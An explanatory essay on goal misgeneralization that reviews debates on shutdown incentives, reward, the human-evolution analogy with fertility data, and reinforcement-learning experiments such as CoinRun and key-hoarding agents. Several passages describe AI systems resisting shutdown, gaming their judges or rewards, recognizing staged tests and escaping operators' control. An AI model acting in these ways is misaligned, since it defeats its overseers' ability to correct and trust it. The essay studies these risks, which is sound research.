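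The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow raises a similar objection, arguing that random desires make an agent only somewhat more likely to act in certain ways, and that we shouldn't consider it more likely than not to act to promote its own survival. Clark replies that the incentive doesn't depend on random desires, because if a goal takes time to achieve, being stopped early means achieving less of it. He concedes that this shows the direction of the incentive but not its size, so it can't be used to predict behaviour.

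The conflict between pursuing a goal and accepting correction is a better argument for the asymmetry than the claim that goals are a free parameter, because it describes how improving skill can make alignment worse. Its weak point is the comparison between accepting shutdown and making an arithmetic error. A wrong sum is wrong whatever anyone wants, but accepting shutdown conflicts only with goals that the shutdown would frustrate. If a system's goal includes leaving its operators in control, better planning should help it do so.

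By Soares's argument, deference is therefore fragile if it is only a habit in a system that is pursuing something else. Reward again doesn't determine whether training produces this habit or a goal of deferring, since "leave the operators in control" and "let these characters remove me from these games" would have earned the same reward at OpenMind. Clark adds that whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a loss is still an open empirical question.

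### Feedback on goals

Some critics argue that training on human preferences corrects an AI system's goals about as strongly as reality corrects its beliefs. If a chatbot says it hates dogs and then denies having said so, a developer who notices can penalize the lie, which weakens whatever produced it. AI companies also spend heavily on collecting examples of the behaviour they want, and may increasingly use AI systems to help produce them.

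The critics are right that goals come under some pressure, and in the coin calculation even a few moved coins exerted it. It is less clear that this pressure is as strong as the pressure on skills. People can penalize only the faults they notice, whereas a false belief can make a plan fail even when nobody is watching. A system may also learn to satisfy its judges instead of doing what they want, as in the example of the engineer and the code. Developers can improve a flawed signal once they notice the problem, but to notice it they need another way of judging the system, which may also be flawed.

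Optimists answer that people are inconsistent mainly about borderline cases, and would reliably reject a plan if they understood that it would kill people. That seems right, but much depends on whether people could understand the plans of a system that knows more than they do.

Developers can search for revealing cases instead of waiting for them to turn up by chance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods in which one program trains the agent while another looks for levels with high *regret*, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. In one maze, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. If an agent always runs to that corner, its regret is zero when the cheese is there and high when it isn't, so the second program keeps choosing levels with the cheese elsewhere.

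A policy that comes close enough to minimizing its worst-case regret is provably also close to optimal on every mix of the available levels, which rules out goal misgeneralization within those levels. In the corner-cheese maze, all the methods that aim to minimize worst-case regret led to the intended goal when distinguishing levels made up only 1% of the underlying mix, while ordinary training needed about 10%. In the game with keys and chests, however, one of these methods did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible score badly.

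This is good evidence that feedback can specify a goal much more precisely than ordinary training does. However, the proof assumes that developers can create the revealing situations and reward the right behaviour in them. Both are easy in a maze but much harder if the revealing situation is a real opportunity for a system to escape its operators' control, because nobody could safely let a system fail there, and a capable system might recognize a staged version.

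### What reward does to an agent

So far, the argument has treated a reward function as a statement of a goal that an agent either adopts or doesn't. Turner, who worked on the 2021 result about keeping options open, rejects this view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He focuses on model-free policy gradient methods, a group of reinforcement-learning methods in which the reward adjusts the network after it acts. The adjustment strengthens the computations that led to a high reward, but the agent need not think about reward at all.

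He gives the example of an AI that a person trains by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While it works, its network is mostly processing things like rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. If it later discovers what the button does, nothing in its training has inclined it to press the button for its own sake. It might even avoid pressing it, because doing so would turn it into a system that cares about buttons and no longer puts rubbish in the bin.

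Turner agrees that reward doesn't determine which goal an agent learns. He says that selecting agents for high reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies high reward, so seeking reward for its own sake is only one of the goals consistent with that selection.

His account also exposes a gap in the argument from equal rewards. Training can be far more likely to produce one goal than another even when both earn exactly the same score, because each adjustment acts on whatever the network is already computing. If an agent responds to the sight of the coin when it earns its reward, training may strengthen that response. An agent that responds to the wall at the end of the level may instead get better at finding walls, even if both agents' scores are identical throughout. Reward alone cannot determine which goal an agent learns, but the whole course of training may, so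 a predictable method might produce the intended goal even in an ambiguous environment.

The scope of this account is disputed. An agent that predicts each option's reward and picks the highest does aim at reward, because its designers built it that way. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* relays an objection from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

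Turner originally expected agents to develop aims other than reward before they had any idea of reward. But a language model has already read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about earning it, as Turner later accepted. Designers still can't infer an agent's goal from its reward function alone. Even if the reward were flawless, they would have to study the agent and how it learned to find out what it would pursue in a new situation.

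## Human evolution and contraception as evidence

Supporters of the asymmetry claim also point to human evolution as a real case in which, they say, skills generalized further than goals. In Soares's account, apes ate because they felt hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in doing so they spread their genes. Some of their descendants became clever enough to understand how genes spread, but they still did not eat or have sex for the sake of their genes. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with a calculation about genetic fitness.

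In the analogy between human evolution and AI training, natural selection is the trainer, and the intended goal is *inclusive genetic fitness*, an organism's success in passing on its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. The trained system is the human mind, and its competence is the general ability to learn, plan and invent. The proxies are drives that used to result in descendants, such as the desires for sex, sweet food and status. The distribution shift is the change people made from the Africa of 100,000 years ago to a world of cities, schools and pharmacies.

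Human contraception seems to fit even the strict definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires that the system can still reach the intended goal, because most couples in rich countries could raise more children than they do. The definition also requires a correct training signal, and whether there was one depends on which process counts as the training.

### Minds that carry out adaptations

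Before the 1980s, researchers often modelled animals as if they were trying to maximize their inclusive fitness. This was a useful simplification for studying foraging or mating, but almost nobody took it as a description of how animals decide, according to a commenter on Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). In the late 1980s, the evolutionary psychology pioneers Leda Cosmides and John Tooby explicitly rejected it. They argued that natural selection equips animals with many specialized mechanisms, each responding to something that once correlated with fitness, such as food, mates, territory or kin. Organisms carry out these adaptations rather than calculate fitness. The anthropologist Donald Symons argued in the same period that the number of children people have today is therefore poor evidence of what their minds evolved to do.

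The taste for sweetness is a simple example. When a hungry person tastes sugar, the brain treats the taste as a reward. This once led people to ripe fruit, but the mechanism doesn't estimate future descendants, so it responds to a fizzy drink in much the same way. Similarly, Yudkowsky observes in his early essay *Thou Art Godshatter* that human brains don't check whether sex could lead to a child before making it pleasurable.

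He also points out that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. Natural selection could hardly have given people a desire for something they could not represent. This may be an important difference from language models, which are trained on a lot of text about what people want before developers start to shape their behaviour.

But the missing concept can't be the whole explanation. People have long understood what grandchildren are, and a dominant desire for as many grandchildren as possible would have tracked fitness better than the desires for comfort and novelty do. Natural selection nevertheless produced people who want many things besides grandchildren and often put those other things first.

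### Smaller families

The United Nations (UN DESA, 2025) estimates that world fertility was 2.2 births per woman in 2024, down from 2.9 in 1994. A population with low mortality and no migration needs about 2.1 births per woman to stay the same size in the long run. More than two thirds of the world's people live in countries below that level. In China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine, women have fewer than one child on average.

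The fall began before those thirty years. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives 3.31 births per woman for 1990. Some economists think world fertility has now fallen below replacement. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) describes a paper in which Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick project that world population will peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the UN expects. The exact date when fertility crossed below replacement is uncertain because the estimated gap is only a few hundredths of a child per woman, which may be smaller than the error in the statistics (*Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*).

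UN DESA also reports that the number of people using modern contraceptives rose from 552 million in 1994 to 871 million in 2024. Population growth explains part of this rise, but among women who wanted to avoid pregnancy, the share using a modern method also rose, from about 70% to nearly 78%. Hundreds of millions of people therefore use modern technology to prevent pregnancy, even though natural selection favoured reproduction.

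Contraception is a less clear-cut example than it looks because people limited their families long before the pill. Jacob Cannell, a critic of the sharp left turn argument, says in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023) that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old. Infanticide is older still. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala cites anthropological work on foraging peoples in South America. Of 141 recorded births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 ended in infanticide. The Aché of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children. Young children were a heavy burden because parents had to carry them and guard them constantly in a dangerous forest. Farmers, who could put children to work, had larger families.

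Sotala concludes that natural selection gave people a flexible way of weighing children against other things, and that this mechanism still works as it always did. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that growing wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers. On this view, small modern families would be no more a break with the past than small foraging families were.

Limiting births can increase fitness, which is a problem for the comparison. If parents can feed only three children, having six may leave them with fewer survivors than having three. In a rich and safe country, nearly all children survive whether their parents have two or four, so that reason for stopping at two has mostly gone. People may still be deciding how many children to have as their ancestors did, but the results no longer favour their genes in the same way.

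If people used wealth and status to spread their genes, people with more of both should have more children. Daniel Vining argued in *Social versus Reproductive Success* (1986) that in modern industrial societies they tend to have fewer. In 1993 Daniel Pérusse reported that higher-status men in a Quebec sample did not have more children, but they had more sex, enough that they would probably have had more children without contraception and monogamy. The old link between status and sex seems to have survived while the link between sex and children weakened. This was one sample from one society, but it fits the pattern that the proxy explanation predicts.

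Many people still want children. UNFPA, the UN's population fund, surveyed 108,926 internet-connected adults aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries for its *Findings Overview* (2026). Two children was the most common ideal in five of the seven regional groups, and people in much of sub-Saharan Africa more often wanted larger families. Eight in ten rated the joy children bring as an important reason for having them. Respondents aged 35 to 39 tended to have fewer children than their ideal, according to Down To Earth's *Hopeful about the future, uncertain about family*.

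UN News' *Young people value partnership and parenthood but barriers block their dreams* (2026) attributes falling fertility to economic and housing constraints rather than a rejection of family life. A survey of attitudes can't establish why fertility is falling, and people without internet access may answer differently. But it shows that a direct desire for children has survived the decline. An ideal of two children is also far below what someone trying to have as many descendants as possible would want.

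### Whether people have abandoned the goal

Soares uses thought experiments to test whether people maximize fitness. In one, somebody offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a mechanism that is better at leading you to safety and food, and to make you more attractive to compensate for any effect on your love life. Somebody who cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares expects most people to refuse. He also asks parents whether they would stop loving their children if the children moved to a body without genes. If they wouldn't, they love their children rather than the genes.

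He grants that there is probably no small change to human psychology that would greatly increase a person's fitness, since natural selection should already have produced it. That argument applies mainly to the conditions in which humans evolved. In a country where nearly all children survive, a slightly stronger desire for a third child could greatly increase fitness.

Byrnes says that if people explicitly wanted to maximize their fitness, they would be bidding their life savings for the chance to become sperm donors. Sperm donation is already available and could give a man many descendants he would not have to support, but very few men value it that highly.

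Cannell thinks such examples miss the point, because he judges natural selection by its results. He says there are more than 10,000 times as many copies of human genes as of a typical great ape species' genes. Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine* that humans and their livestock now make up more than 96% of all mammals by weight. Cannell adds that if intelligence usually caused a species to stop reproducing, archaeologists might have found the ruins of civilizations built by extinct species, but he knows of none.

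Several people replied to Cannell that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not whatever makes a species numerous. One commenter imagines a gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring than others, while each copy of it slightly reduces everybody's offspring. This gene will spread through the whole species, even if the species then dies out. By this measure, the question is whether individual people try to increase their genes' share of the next generation, and mostly they do not.

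Cannell answers that selection also acts on groups and species, and that his argument does not depend on the exact measure, since humans have not failed completely by any reasonable one. He has a point about the size of the failure. The large human population is evidence that a gap between a trainer's goal and a mind's goals need not quickly reduce the trainer's result to zero. It is weaker evidence that the goal carried over, because population growth is partly a measure of competence: farming and medicine allowed more children to survive. One of Cannell's critics also warns that if we assume the most extreme result of a search was its target all along, every search will appear to have succeeded.

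In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), Katja Grace defines the target of selection more broadly still. She argues that selection in its widest sense favours whatever comes into existence and lasts, including ideas and tools as well as genes. People have far fewer children than they could, but they may spread to other stars, and humanity would then have done extremely well by this standard. She allows for a large chance that people will destroy themselves first.

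Commenters objected that selection within a species readily favours individuals who are driving the whole group to extinction. Survival is also a flawed test because it helps with almost any goal, so a capable species would probably try to survive whether or not natural selection had given it a particular aim. A long human future would therefore be poor evidence that AI systems will keep the goals their designers choose, unless the designers only want the systems to survive.

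Grace's argument does reveal a real ambiguity. Natural selection has only ever rewarded genes made of DNA, so "spread DNA" and "spread whatever carries your inheritance" fit the historical record equally well, just as two goals fitted the CoinRun agent's training. If people one day replaced their DNA with a better material, there may be no right answer as to whether they had achieved the original goal or abandoned it. But contraception is an easier case, because a person who chooses to have no children usually leaves fewer descendants on either reading of the goal.

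### Whether fitness was ever the target

Sotala's more fundamental objection is that natural selection never trained anyone to maximize fitness, so people can't have departed from that goal. Evolution selected for particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it selected for each.

Sotala illustrates this with a breeder who likes light-coloured moths. One gene controls colour, with a light and a dark version. The breeder lets all the lightest moths breed, but only some of the others. On average, each copy of the light version leaves 45 copies in the next generation, and each copy of the dark version leaves 32.5. These numbers, the fitnesses of the two versions, measure how much the breeder favours light moths, but it would be odd to say that the breeder is trying to produce fitness. The same arithmetic applies when birds select moths by eating the ones they can see.

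*Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports him on the definition. It compares four definitions of fitness and argues that under each, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection, so biologists can state the basic theory without mentioning fitness.

Sotala also points out that the favoured traits change. In England, light moths did better until factories blackened the cities, then dark moths did better, and then light ones did again when the air became cleaner. Some bacteria gain by producing a toxin along with its antidote. Once all their neighbours are immune, making the toxin wastes energy, and once none of them make the toxin, so does making the antidote. When no bacteria have either, the toxin becomes useful again. An AI developer who wants a system to recognize pictures does not keep reversing the criterion like this.

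Sotala therefore compares training an AI on human values with selecting humans to care about their offspring. Most people still care about their offspring a great deal, and he cites a study in which only 22% of respondents neither had nor wanted children. People also enjoy sex, food and stories, as their ancestors did. Natural selection favoured a mixture of desires, and the others sometimes outweigh the desire to care for offspring. He suggests that if developers train an AI system for only one thing, its goal might generalize better than human desires have.

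One commenter's detailed reply seems to me to weaken the objection considerably. Unlike the breeder, natural selection favoured dark moths only because darkness helped them survive and reproduce, and it stopped favouring them when darkness stopped helping. Selection for survival and reproduction explains these changes, which selection for any particular colour cannot. Similarly, when a program learns Go by playing against copies of itself, training may encourage a trick that works against weak early opponents and discourage it once it fails, but the program is rewarded for winning throughout.

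The commenter also agrees with Sotala that people still have the drives that selection gave them. The argument is that these drives persist but no longer have the same consequences, so it doesn't require a new drive to appear.

Sotala replied by distinguishing two versions of the argument. He accepted the weak version, that a trained mind may keep doing what it learned to do after this stops serving the purpose it was trained for. He rejected the strong version, that human history gives us reason to expect a *catastrophic* departure from that purpose by default. The commenter thought the argument needed only the weak version. The weak version is enough to show that a mind can stay competent while its goals diverge from the purpose of its training, but not how far they will diverge.

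### Selection still acts on family size

The trainer in this story has not stopped working. People with more children pass on more copies of their genes, and if genes influence how many children people have, each generation should inherit slightly more of the genes that go with large families. Animal breeders use a formula to estimate such changes:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

*R* is the change in the average from one generation to the next. *S*, the *selection differential*, is the average among parents, counting each parent once for each child, minus the average among all adults. *h*² is the *heritability*, the share of the variation between people that comes from genetic differences that children reliably inherit.

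For number of children, *S* is simply the variance divided by the mean. Larger families supply more of the next generation, so a randomly chosen child comes from a larger family than the average adult has. Take a mean of 1.7 children, a variance of 1.5 and a heritability of 0.1, all chosen for illustration. Then *S* is 1.5/1.7, or about 0.88, and

*R* = 0.1 × 0.88 ≈ 0.09 children per generation.

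The inputs are plausible, though none describes a particular country. A mean of 1.7 suits a fairly low-fertility population. If 20% of adults have no children, 20% have one, 38% have two, 14% have three, 6% have four and 2% have five, the mean is 1.72 and the variance is 1.48. Heritability is the least certain input, and the rise is proportional to it, so a heritability of 0.2 would double the rise. An increase of 0.09 on a base of 1.7 is about 5%. This is roughly consistent with a textbook quoted by Sotala, which says that selection would raise average fitness by a few per cent per generation if nothing else changed.

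The calculation assumes that:

- men and women have the same mean and variance, and genes affect both in the same way;
- children are equally likely to survive and have children of their own, whatever the size of the family;
- people with large and small families have children at similar ages, since early births would also speed up the spread of genes;
- surroundings stay the same, and the genetic variation does not run out.

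The assumption that surroundings stay constant is false. World fertility fell by 0.7 births per woman in the thirty years to 2024, roughly one generation, which is about eight times the calculated rise per generation. If conditions stopped changing today, a population at 1.7 births per woman would need four or five generations at the calculated rate to return to 2.1. Changes in schooling, work and housing can easily hide an effect this small.

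A recovery in births wouldn't show that people had acquired the goal of spreading their genes either. Selection would favour a stronger desire for children, but it would equally favour forgetting to use a condom. Families and religions may also pass on the practice of having many children without any difference in genes. Some commenters on Cannell's essay mention the Amish as a group that could grow this way, while others think outside influence would eventually reduce such groups' fertility too. In each case, selection changes behaviour through whatever inherited differences exist, and much more slowly than people change their surroundings.

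### Evolution as a model of AI training

Even if humans did depart from the goal, this is evidence about AI only if natural selection resembles AI training in the relevant ways. Quintin Pope, one of the critics whose arguments Byrnes reviews, thinks it does not. Byrnes agrees that the two processes are too different for detailed lessons to transfer, but he draws a more worrying conclusion from a better comparison.

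The disagreement begins with what should count as training. Natural selection changes a population's genes slightly from one generation to the next, but it does not adjust a person's brain during life. Each brain learns for itself. Even at two adjustments a second, a deliberately low estimate, a brain makes more than a billion adjustments in twenty years. Selection responds only to who ends up with descendants, not to the individual adjustments. AI developers adjust the network directly and can look at its answers as they go.

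Byrnes therefore compares the genome with a program's training code. The table sets his comparison beside the usual one.

| In humans | Natural selection as the training | Lifetime learning as the training |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The training process | A search by the programmers for better code and settings |
| The genome | What training changes | The training code, including the reward function |
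| Learning during life | Part of how the finished system works | The training run |
| An adult | The system in use | The trained system |

Under the right-hand reading, each human lifetime is a separate training run. A forager 100,000 years ago and an office worker today come from runs with almost the same code and very different data. The office worker did not learn in the forager's environment and then move to a new one, so the critics conclude that comparing the two cannot show that a trained system's goals fail outside its training distribution. A closer human parallel would be an adult whose circumstances change completely, such as someone who grows up poor and suddenly becomes rich.

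This objection is strong against the simplest version of the analogy, especially for systems that stop learning when developers release them, but it is weaker for systems that keep learning. Byrnes illustrates this with a story about "Ev", a fictional demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high inclusive fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn, with a reward function made up of innate drives, such as pain to discourage injury and sweetness to encourage eating. She tests the design in Africa, adjusts it until people behave much as a fitness maximizer would, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are playing video games, following fashions and raising puppies. Some take drugs to suppress the hunger or change the attention that she gave them, and others take hormones to prevent pregnancy.

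Ev wrote every line of the code, but she still could not foresee what people would want once they had invented many new options. Byrnes expects AI developers to face similar surprises if their systems can discover new things for themselves. He does not claim that every surprise would be bad. Because Ev is fictional, he points out, readers can decide for themselves whether she would be pleased to find humans living in computers.

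The story also changes what kind of failure contraception is. If natural selection is the training, its signal was correct and people learned proxies, so contraception is a case of goal misgeneralization. If lifetime learning is the training, the reward function is the set of innate drives, which reward sex whether or not it can lead to a child. A couple who use contraception still get the reward that Ev's code gives them, which looks more like reward misspecification, as with the boat that went in circles for points. Byrnes says that ice cream, social media and video games resemble reward hacking, because they satisfy innate drives more directly than anything in the test environment did.

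Under that reading, contraception is weaker evidence for the asymmetry claim, for the same reason the boat is. But the fit is imperfect, because people do not simply seek whatever their brains would reward most. Byrnes says he does not want to take cocaine, and the people who medicate their own hunger are using their competence against one of Ev's drives. So human goals may depart both from what a designer wants and from what the designer's reward function rewards.

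Yudkowsky and Soares returned to evolution in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). One of its examples is sucralose, a sweetener that satisfies the taste for sugar but provides almost no energy. They use such cases to argue that the connection between what a process rewards and what the resulting mind wants is too complicated to predict. The philosopher William MacAskill and other reviewers replied that AI developers have much more control than natural selection had.

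Developers can test a system in invented situations, examine its internal workings and supervise it while it runs. Natural selection could do none of this, and Ev left her humans unsupervised for 100,000 years. Developers can also plan for failures they foresee, and many of Ev's surprises look predictable in hindsight. Byrnes accepts that supervision in particular makes a big difference, but he doubts that tests can give much confidence about a system that will later have ideas nobody has had before. He notes that he has little idea what humanity will eventually want, even though he has watched many people and can examine his own mind. He also expects some developers to choose their systems' drives carelessly.

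These differences affect how likely a split is and how soon anyone would notice it, but they don't make one impossible. If a system's supervisors can't understand its plans, or let it run for long periods without checking on it, its situation becomes more like that of Ev's humans.

### How much one species can show

Humans show that strong selection for one result can produce minds that understand the result and can pursue it, but mostly pursue other things. Humans are better evidence than a game-playing agent in one respect, because they meet the condition Yudkowsky and Soares attach to their prediction.

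But a single case is weak evidence of how often this happens. If the goals of only one in ten species that reached human-level ability diverged from fitness in this way, there would still be a 10% chance of finding such a divergence in the only species we can examine. The human case is evidence against the idea that divergence almost never happens, but it does much less to distinguish a rate of 30% from one of 90%. The billions of people alive add little evidence, since they all inherited nearly the same drives from the same process. Cannell's argument from missing ruins has a similar weakness. We also know of no other species that reached this level of ability and survived, and people would not be here to discuss the matter if their own ancestors had died out.

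We also can't tell from human evolution which of its features caused the split. People evolved several competing drives and no concept of fitness, selection acted only once a generation, and no one supervised the results. AI developers may face some of these handicaps and avoid others. Researchers can't rerun human evolution with one of these features removed, but they can remove one from an artificial agent's training and compare the results.

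## Experiments in which agents competently pursued the wrong goal

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) described four experiments that were, as far as they knew, the first explicit demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They published a revised version in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with Langosco as first author. Experiments on game-playing agents are quick to repeat, since one training run takes about thirty hours on a single graphics processor.

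All four experiments used the same method. The researchers took a game from Procgen, a set of simple arcade games whose levels are generated by a program, and rewarded an agent for exactly what they wanted it to do. In the training levels, a proxy was correlated with the intended goal. They then changed the levels to remove this correlation and observed the agent's behavior without further training. The agents saw only the game's pixels, and most trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps.

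Koch and colleagues used games from Procgen, which was designed to test whether skills carry over to new levels, so an agent can't do well by memorizing a route. They say that goal misgeneralization requires varied training, because agents that see too little variety tend to memorize sequences of actions that stop working when conditions change. They chose games that build robust skills because they wanted agents that would stay competent after the change. Their results are therefore evidence about what happens to an agent's goal when its skills survive a change in conditions, but not about how often skills survive.

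### Moving the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simpler version of games like Sonic. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, as does reaching the 1,000-step time limit.

Koch and colleagues tested the agent on new levels, with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agent sometimes ran into the coin by accident on its way to the end, but often missed it.

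They also trained a series of agents with the coin in a random place 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the time. They tested each one with the coin always moved and counted two kinds of failure. In a wrong-goal run, the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level. In a capability failure, it died or got stuck before reaching either.

Wrong-goal runs became rarer as the share of moved coins rose. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a web forum post by Koch (username jbkjr) and Langosco (2021), presented the same results. A commenter there noted that moving 2% of the coins had cut wrong-goal runs to about a third, while capability failures had become more frequent.

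The rise in capability failures is harder to interpret than the fall in wrong-goal runs. The commenter guessed that an agent trained with a few moved coins might learn that it should do something more complicated than run right, without becoming competent enough to do it.

Another possible reason is that an agent heading for the end can choose a safe route, while an agent heading for the coin must go wherever the coin is, even if monsters are next to it. The coin-seeking agent might die more often even if it were equally skilful. If so, part of the apparent loss of competence was a side effect of learning the right goal.

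### How much the coin mattered

An agent that ignores the coin will still collect some coins by accident, so Koch and colleagues compared their agent with a baseline that could not see the coin. The agent trained on ordinary levels did slightly better than this baseline, which suggests that it did not ignore the coin completely.

Two replications found that agents learned the same wrong goal, but found less evidence that the coin influenced them. Shah and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, and averaged the results over ten training runs. In tests, the agents earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible as when it was visible, which suggests that they collected nearly all of their coins by accident.

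Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested an agent trained on ordinary *CoinRun* levels in levels where the coin had been moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of these levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that ignored the screen and chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. Armstrong and colleagues thought the difference could plausibly come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They saw the agent run past coins and, in one level, jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. Their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Koch and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

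An agent that moves right through random actions collects nearly as many coins as one trained for 200 million steps, so the number of coins collected is also a poor measure of competence. The evidence that the trained agent kept its skills is that it still got past enemies and obstacles on levels it had never seen.

### Correcting the goal

Shah and colleagues also varied where the coin could appear in training. When it could be anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agents learned to collect it wherever it was, including in parts of the level where they had never seen a coin. The agents' goal therefore generalized well beyond the training levels once the coin was no longer always at the end.

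Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the goal without giving any reward in the new levels, using a proprietary method called ACE:

1. The agent trains on ordinary levels, then explores 50 levels with moved coins and records what it sees there.
2. The method compares these records with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produces two guesses about the true reward. In CoinRun, one guess amounted to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
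3. A person looks at a picture that typifies each guess and picks the right one.
4. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, scoring itself by the chosen guess.

They also tested a "prudent" version that skips the person's choice and pursues the average of the two guesses.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the moved coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward movement | 55.50% |
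| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, prudent version | 65.42% |
| ACE, with one choice by a person | 71.70% |

The method changed the goal, since the ACE agent turned back for a coin that the ordinary agent left behind. This suggests that a learner can sometimes list the goals consistent with its training and let a person choose between them, which would take much less work than moving thousands of coins.

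The result has important limits, though. The agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. It also needed access to levels in which the two goals led to different behavior, and a developer who doesn't foresee a shift can't provide these. CoinRun had only two obvious candidate goals, both easy to show in a picture, while a more general system might have many possible goals that are hard to depict.

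### "Move right" or "move to the wall"

Researchers who know that the agent isn't seeking the coin still have to work out what it is seeking. Koch and colleagues' agents have two learned parts. The *actor* chooses the actions. The *critic* estimates how much reward to expect from the current situation, and training uses this estimate to adjust the actor. The two parts can learn different things because only the actor chooses actions.

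The team showed the critic 950 images from various stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's value estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the team traced which parts of the screen affected the estimates most, the wall at the end mattered at least as much as the coin. The critic had apparently learned to value being next to the wall, where the coin had always been in training.

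The critic gave the highest value to the spot just before the end wall, but the actor had not learned to seek the wall. The team built levels in which the character could pass through this wall. An agent trying to reach it should have stopped there or come back after overshooting. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right.

The actor's behavioural goal was therefore "move right" rather than "reach the end of the level". These two goals lead to the same behaviour in ordinary levels, and even in levels where the coin has been moved. The team calls the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" because the actor learned from a critic that had itself learned a proxy. They warn that an agent could pursue a wrong goal even if its critic had learned to value the right things.

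Jacob Hilton and colleagues examined the internals of an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun and found that it seemed to value the coin and had a feature that detected coins. When jbkjr and Langosco later applied the same tools to levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer raised the estimated value, and no single feature clearly tracked it. They called some of these results inconclusive.

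Hilton replied that the agent was undoubtedly best described as trying to reach the end, but he questioned what the tools had shown. The network had trained on the original CoinRun, while the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which looks slightly different. The team had also used the altered levels to choose which features to examine, so they could have overlooked a coin feature that mattered less there, which makes the behavioural tests stronger evidence than the results from the tools.

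### Cheese, lines and gems

In the first maze experiment, the agent had to find a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training but could be anywhere in the test. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner. This rules out one explanation of the CoinRun result, that the CoinRun agent was merely holding down the right arrow. An agent can't reach the corner of a new maze by repeating one movement, so the maze agent must have kept its ability to find its way.

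In the published version of the second maze experiment, the team trained an agent to reach a randomly placed yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 test runs, following colour rather than shape. Similarly, in the 2021 version, an agent trained to reach a yellow gem preferred a yellow star to a red gem. Researchers later retrained agents from different random starting points, and most also preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

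This result is a weaker example of a lost goal than the first maze. The designers rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow line, and nothing in the reward indicated whether the shape or the color mattered. If they had intended "find yellow things", the agent would have generalized perfectly. The experiment shows that an agent may consistently resolve such an ambiguity one way without instruction, and then pursue that goal skillfully.

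### Hoarding keys

In the fourth experiment, the agent moves through a maze of keys and locked chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and earns a reward, while picking up a key earns nothing. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. This gained it nothing and delayed a reward that was worth more if it came sooner. The top right corner of its screen displayed the keys it was carrying, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of the level trying to collect these pictures of keys and left the remaining chests unopened.

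This experiment is the closest of the four to human evolution because the proxy was a means to the intended goal, as eating was for our ancestors, rather than something that only accompanied it. An agent needs keys to open chests and collects them more often than it gets rewards, so one that values keys for their own sake does well while keys are scarce.

This case is less clear-cut than CoinRun because the agent usually did open chests, so it had not entirely lost the intended goal. A commenter suggested that it had learned to "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", which would be an inefficient order of work rather than a preference for keys. Chasing pictures of keys also involved a failure of capability as well as of goal, since the agent was still pursuing keys but couldn't tell a key in the maze from one it already had.

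### Gridworlds, a partner and a language model

Shah and colleagues (2022) set out to show that the problem was not limited to one kind of game or training. They looked for cases in which a system behaved badly in a new situation but visibly kept its skills and did nearly as well as possible at another task that an observer could name. This table lists their main examples.

| Example | Intended goal | Goal that fits the behaviour | Skill kept |
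|---|---|---|---|
| Monster game | Collect apples and avoid monsters | Collect apples and shields | Collecting things and dodging monsters |
| Tree game | Chop trees sustainably | Chop trees as fast as possible | Chopping trees |
| Arithmetic with a language model | Work out the answer with as few questions as possible | Ask a question, then work out the answer | Asking for values and doing arithmetic |
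| Coloured spheres with a partner | Visit the spheres in the right order | Follow the partner | Getting past obstacles and imitating |
| InstructGPT (uncertain) | Be helpful, truthful and harmless | Be informative, even when this is harmful | Answering questions in good English |

**The monster game** is played on a small grid, where each apple earns a point and each collision with a monster loses one. A shield earns nothing, but it destroys the next monster that hits the agent carrying it. Shah and colleagues trained agents on games of 25 steps and tested them on games of 200. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so shields are worth collecting. In longer games, agents often destroy all the monsters, after which shields are useless. The agents kept collecting them anyway, at the expense of apples.

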